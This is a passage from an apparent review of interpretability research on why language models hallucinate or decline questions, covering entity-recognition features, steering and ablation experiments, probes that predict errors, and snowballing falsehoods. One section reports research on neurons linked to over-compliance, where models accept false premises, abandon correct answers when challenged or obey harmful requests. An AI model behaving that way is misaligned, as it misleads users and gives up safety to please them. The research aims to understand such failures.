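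The added vector was about twice as long as the original residual-stream vector. If the two are at right angles, their sum is about 2.2 times as long as the original. Later components rescale the stream before using it, so the original content shrinks to about 45 percent of its usual size. Steering at this strength therefore adds a signal but also weakens whatever the model had represented about the name. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength, which would weaken the original content to a similar degree.

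In one example, the unsteered model answered "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a steering strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the main test's range of 400 to 550, it misidentified Barnhorst, a basketball player, as a professional soccer player. At 1,100, its output was barely coherent.

Ferrando and colleagues steered at both the last token of the name and the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They had selected the features for their activity at the name, so part of the effect may come from adding the direction just before the model's reply. Steering at the name alone would be a more direct test of recognition.

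Removing the unknown-entity direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Removal doesn't require choosing a strength, and its effect is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it declines. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, before it learned to act as an assistant, so Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a distinction the model already made.

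The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on known ones. The unknown-entity feature increased Llama's refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but the known-entity feature didn't reduce them.

### Attention to the name

In the recall pathway, attention heads in upper layers copy attributes from the name to the last position. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads in Gemma 2 2B attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction at an unknown name increased it. For the Gemma models, they added the directions at a strength of 100, much lower than in the refusal test.

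They then compared each feature with ten random features on 100 prompts. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven for Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and in all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more in nine comparisons.

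The recognition state may therefore act in two ways, by making a refusal more likely and by limiting how much the model retrieves about the name. Ferrando and colleagues also patched states from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones, which sets the mediator to a value it naturally takes. But they used patching to measure which attribute the model favoured, such as Lakers or Warriors, and steering to study refusals. Patching only the feature's natural value and counting refusals would test whether the feature also affects refusals within its normal range.

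### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLPs with an approximation built from 30 million features, most of them easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features influenced one another on individual prompts. They then tested these influences by changing the features in the original model.

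Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked which sport he plays, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress the group, and the model answers basketball.

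Most of the interventions fitted this account:

- When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- When they inhibited those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- When they activated the "unknown name" features for Jordan, the model still didn't refuse.

The third result differs from the one in Gemma 2 2B, where adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. In Haiku, the "known answer" features may keep suppressing refusal regardless of how active the "unknown name" features are.

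The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the diagrams could not have shown the change in attention that Ferrando and colleagues describe.

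### Newer and larger models

The default seems to vary between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked three small open models 784 questions: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure ones and 488 about events after the training data ended. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. It refused only questions about recent events, nearly all of which mention a year. It never refused the obscure questions, although it got about two thirds of them wrong.

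Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that a recent date triggers refusal. A search through 32,768 sparse autoencoder features found several that mark refusals but none that marks false answers in general. The autoencoder reproduced only about half of the variance in the activations, so such a signal could still exist. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5 percent of the recent questions that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to how developers train models after pretraining. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly.

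Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Haiku as a model that declines by default. Ferrando and colleagues' results support this less clearly, because the unsteered Gemma 2 2B answered many questions about unknown names, and the known-entity feature had little effect on refusals. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) amplified an unknown-name feature in layer 22 of the same model up to 50-fold without changing its refusals.

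Outside researchers can't read the activations of the latest commercial models, so their evidence about these models is behavioural. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 percent of invented names. Some of these names may belong to real people, but false recognition evidently persists in larger models. A model's statements about its knowledge can also differ from its internal state. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "yes", and steering with the known- or unknown-entity feature changed this answer only slightly.

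### Whether to answer and what to answer

A particular false answer $f$ has probability

$$P(f) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(f \mid \text{answers}).$$

A recognition state that only controls refusal affects whether the model answers, not whether it says "Pickleball" or "Tennis". Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin removed the refusal, but the sport the model then named had to come from elsewhere in the network.

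Kazei's steering experiment on Qwen3-1.7B separates the two factors fairly well. Kazei trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse or give a false answer, then added the probe's direction to the model's state at the last token of the prompt, or subtracted it. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each type. Steering strength is given as a multiple of the state's length.

| Original response | Pushed away from refusal (1.2) | Pushed towards refusal (0.9) |
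|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 77% wrong, 17% refused | 100% refused |
| Wrong answer | 10% refused | 30% refused |
| Correct answer | 93% correct, 7% wrong | 57% correct, 30% wrong |

When pushed away from refusal, the model attempted 25 of the 30 questions it had refused and got 23 of them wrong, so removing the refusal revealed almost no hidden knowledge. Most of its correct answers stayed correct under the same push, so the direction has little to do with whether the model can retrieve a fact.

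Pushing the model's activations towards refusal made 97 percent of the wrong answers open like a refusal, typically with "As of", but only 30 percent became actual refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by writing the opening words for the model without changing its activations, as we would expect if the first word mediates the whole effect of the push. But with 30 questions, a measured 30 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 49 percent, so the two methods could differ considerably.

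The same push also made 9 of the 30 correct answers wrong. It turned the same number of wrong answers into refusals, so in equal samples of correct and wrong answers, it produced about as many false answers as it prevented.

These experiments test a direction near the output and don't show whether recognising a name normally controls it. In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei found that adding a vector slightly shorter than the state turned 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with at most 20 percent for vectors in random directions. Ferrando and colleagues obtained a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent in the same model, but needed a vector about twice the length of the state.

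The second factor, the choice of a false answer, depends on what the model associates with the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models prefer famous names when they choose between scientists. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17 percent in those cases and 34 percent in the others. The paper attributes the errors to associations with particular institutions, awards or fields, which can override the decisive condition in the question.

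The two factors may not be fully independent. If the unknown-entity feature reduces attention to the name, it could also change which answer the model gives when it answers. To test this, researchers could steer with the feature, force the model to begin an answer, and compare the probabilities of the possible attributes with those in an unsteered run.

### Half-known names

A model can recognise a name without being able to answer the question about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Substantially inhibiting them made the model refuse. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors,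 these features were inactive and the model declined. Activating them made it invent a paper. Karpathy's name seems to have suppressed the refusal, while his association with deep learning made that title plausible.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one attribute but failed on at least one other for 1,865 of 3,669 entities, about half. Their criterion was generous, because they counted an attribute as recalled if the tokens of the right answer were among the model's 500 most probable predictions. They argue from this result that dividing entities into known and unknown is too coarse. The labels used by Ferrando and colleagues have this problem, because a player counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets the others wrong.

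Recognition at the name also can't explain why a model would answer one of the prompts "Andrej Karpathy was born in" and "Andrej Karpathy wrote the paper" but decline the other. The activations at the name are identical in both, because they can't depend on later words, so the difference must arise after the name. Tamoyan and colleagues took their activations from the end of the prompt, after both the name and the relation. Their probe on Gemma 2 2B predicted with 82 percent accuracy whether the model could recall the particular fact, compared with 51 percent for a random baseline. This signal may not affect whether the model answers.

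Some questions contain no unfamiliar name. One of Kazei's obscure questions is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named another actor. A state that responds only to unknown names could not have prevented this error.

Recognition can also mean picking out the right answer from a list. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers, first as an open question and then as multiple choice. For papers with at most two citations, the model almost never recalled the authors, but it chose the right ones more often than chance. According to the paper, the gap between recognition and recall should be largest when memory is of intermediate strength, because a very weak memory supports neither and a strong one supports both. If a model's recognition state responds to such partial memories,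 it would let the model attempt questions on which recall is likely to fail.

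## Signals that predict hallucination but may not cause it

A probe can often predict from a model's activations whether its answer is false. If those activations help to cause the error, changing them should change the answer. Kenneth Li and colleagues published early evidence for this in 2023 with Inference-Time Intervention, which uses probes to find directions associated with truth and adds them to the activations as the model writes. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method improves factual accuracy on TruthfulQA.

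TruthfulQA is a favourable test for such a method. A model that repeats a popular misconception may also have learned the right answer, in which case the intervention only has to change which of the two it gives. The benchmark also accepts some evasive replies, so an intervention that only made the model more cautious could raise the model's score. Later studies used other questions, and in most of these studies the signals that predicted errors gave little or no control over the errors.

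### A detector's verdict and the model's text

A linear probe multiplies each number in a state $h$ by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the state, then

$$\text{change in the probe's score} = u \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{change in the log-odds} \approx g \cdot \delta,$$

where $u$ contains the probe's weights and $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds of the false answer. Training chooses $u$ to separate true answers from false ones. The model's later layers determine $g$, and nothing in the probe's training makes $u$ resemble it.

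Suppose two numbers in a model's internal state are always equal, but later layers use only the first. A probe that reads only the second will predict the answer just as well as one that reads the first. Patching the second number changes that probe's score but not the answer, so the second number predicts the answer without mediating it.

Studies of neurons often use sparse probes, which are trained with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. If several neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe may keep only one, and training does not favor the one that affects the answer.

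### Neurons linked to compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a sparse probe to search six open models for neurons that predict false answers. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question, then kept 1,000 answers to questions that the model always got right and 1,000 to questions that it always got wrong without declining. For each MLP neuron $j$, with activation $z_j$ and output weights $w_j$, they measured

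$$\frac{\|z_j w_j\|}{\|\sum_k z_k w_k\|},$$

the size of the neuron's output relative to that of its whole layer. They averaged this over the tokens of the answer and trained the probe on the averages.

The neurons with positive weights, called H-Neurons, made up 0.01 to 0.35 per thousand neurons. Llama-3.1-8B had about nine among its 458,752 neurons. On new trivia questions, the probes classified 70 to 84 percent of answers correctly, compared with 56 to 68 percent for probes on the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, accuracy ranged from 43 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, which is below chance, to 97 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

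These scores are weak evidence of what produced the answers, because the model computes the activations at an answer token only after it has picked that token. If the answer is a single token, none of the measured activity can have caused it. The neurons might be responding to a false answer that is already in the text.

To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed false information in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, presumably in percentage points per unit of the factor. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user even when that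 means being untruthful or unsafe.

The paper reports results for random neurons only as a baseline for prediction, so we don't know how much scaling random neurons would change compliance. One of the four measures is also ambiguous. It counts a model as over-compliant when the model follows false information in its prompt, but that answer is faithful if hallucination is defined as disagreement with the source.

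More importantly, Gao and colleagues used wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions to find the neurons, but none of the four measures tracks such answers. They did check trivia accuracy with the neurons suppressed, but they used the result to decide how sparse the probe should be, so any improvement in accuracy would not be independent evidence.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether scaling hallucination neurons changes accuracy. They selected the neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code, then scaled them in three models while each model answered 200 new questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven additional errors in 3,600 answers. Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

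Both studies could be right if the neurons affect how willing a model is to answer a question but not which answer it picks. Several of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks offer a fixed set of answers, such as multiple choice, and leave little room for declining. On those tasks, a neuron that makes the model more willing to answer could have no effect on accuracy. Researchers could test this by scaling the same neurons in the same model and separately counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals on open questions, half of them about invented things.

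### What the detectors respond to

Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether a probe trained in one domain works in another. The average AUROC across five models was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, they count any wrong benchmark answer as a hallucination, even a wrong sentiment label for a financial phrase, so probes from different domains may be detecting different kinds of failure.

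The format of the questions may partly explain how well probes transferred between domains. They transferred best between law and science, with AUROCs of about 0.7. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains involve structured reasoning, but both datasets also consist of multiple-choice questions. The moral and code datasets both require a choice between two labels, and in one model a probe trained on code scored only 0.21 on moral questions. This would happen if the probe had learned which label the model was about to give, and the model's wrong answers were mostly one label on code and the other on moral questions. The test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

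A probe can also score well by recognising where a question comes from. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four sets of medical questions. The probes' AUROCs, between 0.77 and 0.86, appear to come from all four datasets pooled, because the error rates reported beside them match the pooled totals. Error rates differed widely between datasets. PMC-LLaMA-7B, for example, got 75 percent of the questions wrong on one and 7 percent on another.

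The published counts are enough to calculate the AUROC of a detector that scores each question only by its dataset's error rate. The table compares this AUROC with the probe's, and with the AUROCs of probes trained and tested within each of the two datasets of medical exam questions.

| Model | Probe, all datasets | Dataset's error rate alone | Probe within MedMCQA | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
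| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, recognising the dataset alone would give a score close to the probe's. Llama's activations clearly contain more information about errors than the dataset alone provides.

Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons from a layer predicted errors almost as well as the best probe. Selected neurons did better than random ones only in groups smaller than about 50. The researchers infer that many neurons carry the hallucination signal. In at least two of the models, though, the neurons could instead be encoding the type of question, which we would expect to affect activity throughout a layer.

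Changing the selected neurons had little effect. Changing them in one layer moved the outcome by 0.012, while changing random neurons moved it by 0.008. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 comparisons, one for each combination of model and dataset, was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some had little chance of reaching significance, since Llama made only 89 errors on one whole dataset and the intervention used a fifth of the questions.

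This result is unsurprising if the signal partly reflects the type of question, because changing a neuron that distinguishes exam questions from questions about research abstracts need not change the model's answer.

### Neurons behind fabricated citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report more success in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to list computer science papers from memory and checked each paper's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier). For each of these fields, they trained a sparse probe on the activity of 1.77 million neurons. To reduce problems from correlated neurons, they added a second penalty that favours keeping such neurons together, repeated the selection on 20 random subsamples, and kept the neurons selected in more than 60 percent of them.

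They then scaled the neurons for one field at a time while the model wrote new citations. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in the targeted field.

| Field | Neurons | Unchanged | Set to zero | Random neurons set to zero | Multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
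| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that suppression improved performance across fields, but results for year and venue got worse. Each condition covered about 100 citations, so the gains for titles and authors are six or seven more correct entries each. Author accuracy rose to 23.7 percent when they suppressed the author neurons, and to the same figure when they multiplied the DOI neurons by four. If an unrelated change can produce the same gain, the gain from suppression is weak evidence that the author neurons cause wrong names.

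The comparison with random neurons looks better, but much of the difference comes from damage caused by the random ablations. Setting a tiny fraction of random neurons to zero lowered title accuracy by 16.4 points, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi saw almost no change from random neurons. Some of the random sets may have contained an unusually important neuron, or results may vary a lot in samples of this size. Chen and colleagues report p = 0.062 for the comparison, the lowest value their test can give with the four fields that differed.

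Amplification had much larger effects. But multiplying the title neurons by four also reduced the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4 percent, so it seems to have damaged recall in general. The output still had the required structure 99 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test multiplying random neurons by four.

The model wrote a new list each time, so it could cite different papers. If suppressing the title neurons led it to cite more famous papers, accuracy would rise without correcting any particular error. Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the title and authors in the text, asking only for the year, and comparing the same citation with and without the intervention.

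### Steering along a probe's direction

Roy and colleagues avoided the timing problem by reading activations before the model began its answer. They gave 500 trivia questions to each of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They compressed the activations, then computed a steering direction as the difference between the average for questions the model answered wrongly and the average for those it answered correctly. They added this direction to the state at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best, at six strengths up to three standard deviations either way.

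None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers, and neither did a test in the final layer. Based on the published accuracies, the models started with about 2,400 wrong answers, so the main test involved more than 14,000 attempts to correct them.

A correction rate of exactly zero is surprisingly low even for an ineffective direction, because almost any disturbance that changes answers should occasionally produce a right one. Roy and colleagues also report zero corrections when the model sampled its words at random, although some answers should then become right on a second draw without any steering. They don't report how often steering changed an answer, so the vector may have been too small, or a software error may have left it without effect.

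The probes were also weak, with best AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. In five of the seven models, the probability that the model gave its own answer was a better predictor. The paper's introduction gives the largest gaps as 0.157 and 0.087, but its results table gives 0.101 and 0.081 for the same models, with answer probability ahead in both places. The probability of an answer is computed from the model's output and so can't have caused it, which illustrates that a detector's accuracy is weak evidence of causation.

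Galeone and colleagues found a much stronger signal in Gemma 2 2B, where a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones. They then compared a direction for detecting invented names with a direction for producing refusals. The cosine similarity was 0.12 in this model and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

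They didn't take either direction from the probe. Each is the average output vector of some words minus the average of others:

- The detection direction adds "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", and subtracts "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1".
- The refusal direction adds "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracts "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

The lists share "I" and "The" with the same sign, and "It" with opposite signs. If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

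$$\frac{(1 + 1 - 1) \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11.$$

Real word vectors aren't arranged so neatly, but the calculation shows that the choice of words could account for most of the reported similarity. Galeone and colleagues argue that an artefact of word choice wouldn't give similar results with different vocabularies, but it could if the same words overlap in every model.

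The detection direction also worked fairly well for steering. Galeone and colleagues first tested it on 20 invented names. The model refused 12 without steering, 17 when they added the detection direction, and 18 when they rotated that direction by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The one extra refusal from the rotation could easily be chance.

In a larger test, the rotated direction raised refusals from 13 to 60 percent on 30 questions with subtle inventions, such as a plausible-sounding treaty. It caused only one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusals in this model. But the test didn't include the unrotated direction, so it doesn't show that the rotation was needed. A direction built from words like "Unfortunately" could plausibly produce refusals by making their opening words more likely.

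The better test of whether a readable direction can also control the model's behavior used the difference between the average states for invented and real names. This direction separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it reduced refusals. Galeone and colleagues note that the direction may mostly reflect differences between the prompts. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, not far from the magnitude of about 0.02 typical of unrelated directions in a space of this size.

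### Four explanations for a failed intervention

A signal that predicts errors may be only a correlate if changing it corrects none of them. It could reflect the type of question, or it could result from the error and have no effect on later layers.

Another possibility is redundancy: other neurons or layers may carry the same information, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. Vaddi and Vaddi favour this explanation for their result. When they repeated the neuron selection with different random seeds, the resulting sets had an average overlap of 0.467, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. If two sets are the same size, about 64 percent of each also appears in the other. Several different sets can evidently predict errors about equally well, but this doesn't show that any of them causes errors.

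The intervention may also have had the wrong strength, location or sign. Vankadaru and colleagues argue against this because the probability of a correct answer stayed flat as they increased the strength, but every strength they tried could have been too small. A control on another behaviour can at least show that the method works. In such a control for steering in Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues added a direction for output format, which removed unwanted code markers from all their test answers, while none of 100 random directions did.

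Finally, the model may not have the answer. A single vector added to hundreds of questions can't contain the answer to each one. It can only change which of the available answers the model gives, or whether the model declines to answer. The smallest model that Roy and colleagues tested answered 13 percent of the questions correctly, so it probably lacked most of the other answers. They counted only correct answers as successes, so they would not have detected a change from a false answer to "I don't know".

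An experiment could separate these explanations by using two groups of questions from the same dataset. In one group, the model answers correctly under one prompt and falsely under another, as in the HK⁺ errors of Simhi and colleagues. In the other, it never gives the right answer. The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. In each false run, set the signal to the value it has when the model answers correctly. For the first group, this value can come from the same question under the other prompt. For the second, it has to be an average over similar questions.
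2. Train a new probe on the altered activations, in this layer and the later ones, to see whether they still reveal the error.
3. Count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.
4. If the new probe still works, extend the change to the activations it uses and repeat.

| Explanation | Does the new probe still detect the error after step 1? | What happens to the answer? |
|---|---|---|
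| Correlate | No | It stays the same in both groups |
| Redundancy | Yes | It changes only once step 4 has removed the other copies |
| Earlier intervention had the wrong size | No | It changes at step 1 |
| Missing knowledge | No | It can become correct in the first group, but only a refusal or another guess in the second |

More than one explanation can apply to the same signal. A signal might be redundant in a model that also lacks the answer, and then even removing it completely would produce only refusals or new guesses. Step 4 also becomes less specific as it removes more, so the usual controls (random directions and correctly answered questions) matter most in that step.

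The probe's score is useful in step 2 for checking that the intervention reached the signal, but it can't replace the count of answers in step 3. Galeone and colleagues removed the detection direction from Gemma's state for the Norlandia question and found that the model was still almost certain to begin with "Nor". A detector that reads only this direction would lose its whole signal even though the model's next token stayed the same. We also can't tell from that token what the model would go on to write, because "Norlandia is a fictional country" begins with the same token as a sentence that invents a capital for it.

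## False words already written as a cause of later ones

After a model writes a word such as "Yangon", later positions can attend to both that word and the prompt. The internal state that made "Yangon" likely can therefore affect the rest of the answer through the written word or directly, through the prompt's keys and values.

A word the model has written carries much less information than the internal state that produced it. "Yangon" enters the network as the same vector whether the model sampled it with probability 0.6 or 0.05. If later text reflects how uncertain the model was, that information must have come from the model's internal states at the prompt.

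A claim already in the text easily meets the conditions for a mediator, because researchers can identify it before the model writes the later text and replace it with any other claim.

### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied errors that a model makes while defending an earlier error. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions where a wrong answer needs a false justification. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and then claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 rejected its own claim.

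The experiments used three sets of 500 questions. The first set was about whether a number is prime, the second about whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a given university, and the third about whether a list of 12 one-way flights connects two cities.

| Questions | Right answer | ChatGPT: wrong answers | Justification later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | Justification later rejected |
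|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Yes | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | No | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |
| Flights | No | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer can't test for primes or trace a route in a single pass, so the first word is bound to be wrong on some questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which made the models reason before answering, lowered the average error rate from 60 to 9 percent for ChatGPT and from 83 to 4 percent for GPT-4.

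These results fit the idea that the written "No" caused the false factorisation. But Zhang and colleagues never replaced "No" with "Yes" and let the model continue. The new session removed the "No" and also asked a different, easier question. For the primes, "No" was the right answer to every question about a factor, so a model that generally tended to answer "No" would seem to recognise its errors.

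Later models make the same kind of mistake. *HALoGEN* (2025) reuses these question types and quotes an answer in which Llama 2 7B wrote that 8089 is not prime and gave factors whose product is 936.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) intervened on the written words. They put 200 difficult factual questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the smaller ALLaM-2-7B. In 111 answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. The researchers cut off each of these answers at the wrong fact, inserted the right one, and had the model continue.

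Replacing the wrong fact with the right one lowered the share of answers with a later error from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, but replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. On the 97 questions where the model continued after both replacements, later errors appeared in 45 percent of continuations from the right fact and 39 percent of those from the other wrong fact (p = 0.38). We would expect this if later layers respond to which claim is in the text, and whether the claim is true makes no further difference.

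Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that the model could have answered correctly but stayed consistent with its earlier words, can't account for these errors. The models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when the text contained no earlier answer.

The size of the drop is also uncertain because Sadi and colleagues kept only answers in which the model had elaborated on its mistake. Almost any change to such answers would tend to reduce later errors, just as patients recruited when they feel worst tend to improve under any treatment. The effect would be clearer in a sample of wrong answers chosen without regard to what followed them.

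Another of their experiments suggests that the architecture affects how strongly written falsehoods influence an answer. They planted a false statement, such as a wrong capital, among true ones and then asked the model about it. They compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models of similar size and training data. Mamba replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each word. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the planted falsehood in 650 of 666 tests and Mamba in 566. At 1.4 billion, the counts were 648 and 186. The difference remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models could recall correctly. The two model families also differ in other ways, and the researchers, not the models, wrote the false statements.

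### Long answers and later turns

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long answers. An automatic checker with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 to 1.71.

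The rate after a supported claim fell from 74 to 29 percent over the same range. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the rate after an unsupported claim, which is about 80 percent for the smallest model and 50 percent for the largest. Despite the paper's title, the larger models were therefore more reliable in both situations, although the gap between the two rates widened.

A model may also have little information about one part of its subject, such as a person's later career, and make several independent errors in a row there. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on answers that contained both kinds of claim, which controls for the difficulty of the subject as a whole but not for harder parts within it.

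Chakrabarti also tested an intervention in which a stronger model scored the possible next tokens at each step. The procedure lowered the probability of any token on which the two models' disagreement was far from its average. This removed 35 to 74 percent of later unsupported claims. But the first false claim stayed in the text, so the experiment didn't test whether that claim caused the later ones. Each time the procedure intervened, it also supplied information from the stronger model. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling, because users would not normally have a stronger model available.

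In conversations, larger models seem to repeat errors from their earlier replies fairly rarely. In *HalluHard* (2026), 4 percent of the incorrect references in Claude Opus 4.5's first replies came back in later replies, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5 and 20 percent for GPT-5.2. These figures don't include new errors that build on old ones, and some of the repeated references might have appeared even if the model had not seen its first reply.

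### One prompt, twenty answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) compared true and false answers to the same prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers, completed 61 prompts 20 times each. A completion counted as correct or false if it contained a listed phrase. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two false completions. One of these prompts, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", produced 3 correct and 17 false answers.

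Akarlar patched the residual stream at the last token from a correct run into a false run of the same prompt, and vice versa. Each combination of layer and direction had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Patching after the first generated token corrected at most 33.3 percent of false runs (layer 24) and corrupted up to 87.5 percent of correct ones (layer 20). Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor, a region of states that draws in nearby states and is hard to leave, and that a run enters it at the first token.

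The timing of the split follows from the design. All runs of one prompt have the same activations until the software draws a token, so their predictions can differ only after the first draw. Two groups of correct answers that began with different words would also split at that point. In one published example, the correct and false continuations of "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe" both begin with "it", so the first word can't have determined the outcome for that pair.

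The peaks are also what we would expect from chance. The average over all 28 layers was 68.5 percent for corruption and 16.0 percent for correction. If every layer had the same true rate of corruption, a result based on 24 trials would have a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{0.685 \times 0.315 / 24} \approx 0.095.$$

The largest of 28 independent results would typically lie about two standard errors above the mean, at about 87.5 percent. The same calculation for correction gives a peak of about 31 percent. The data therefore give no reason to single out layer 20 or layer 24. Akarlar acknowledges that the choice of the best layers is exploratory.

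Results for the same location also vary a great deal between parts of the paper:

| Patch at layer 20 after the first token | Correction | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Comparison of patch durations | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | not given |

### Whether corruption is easier than correction

Akarlar compares both corruption and correction with the same baseline, so even the averages may overstate how much easier it is to corrupt a run than to correct one. The baseline is 10.4 percent, which is how often the model answers correctly when it samples again. That suits correction, but corruption should be compared with how often sampling again produces a false answer.

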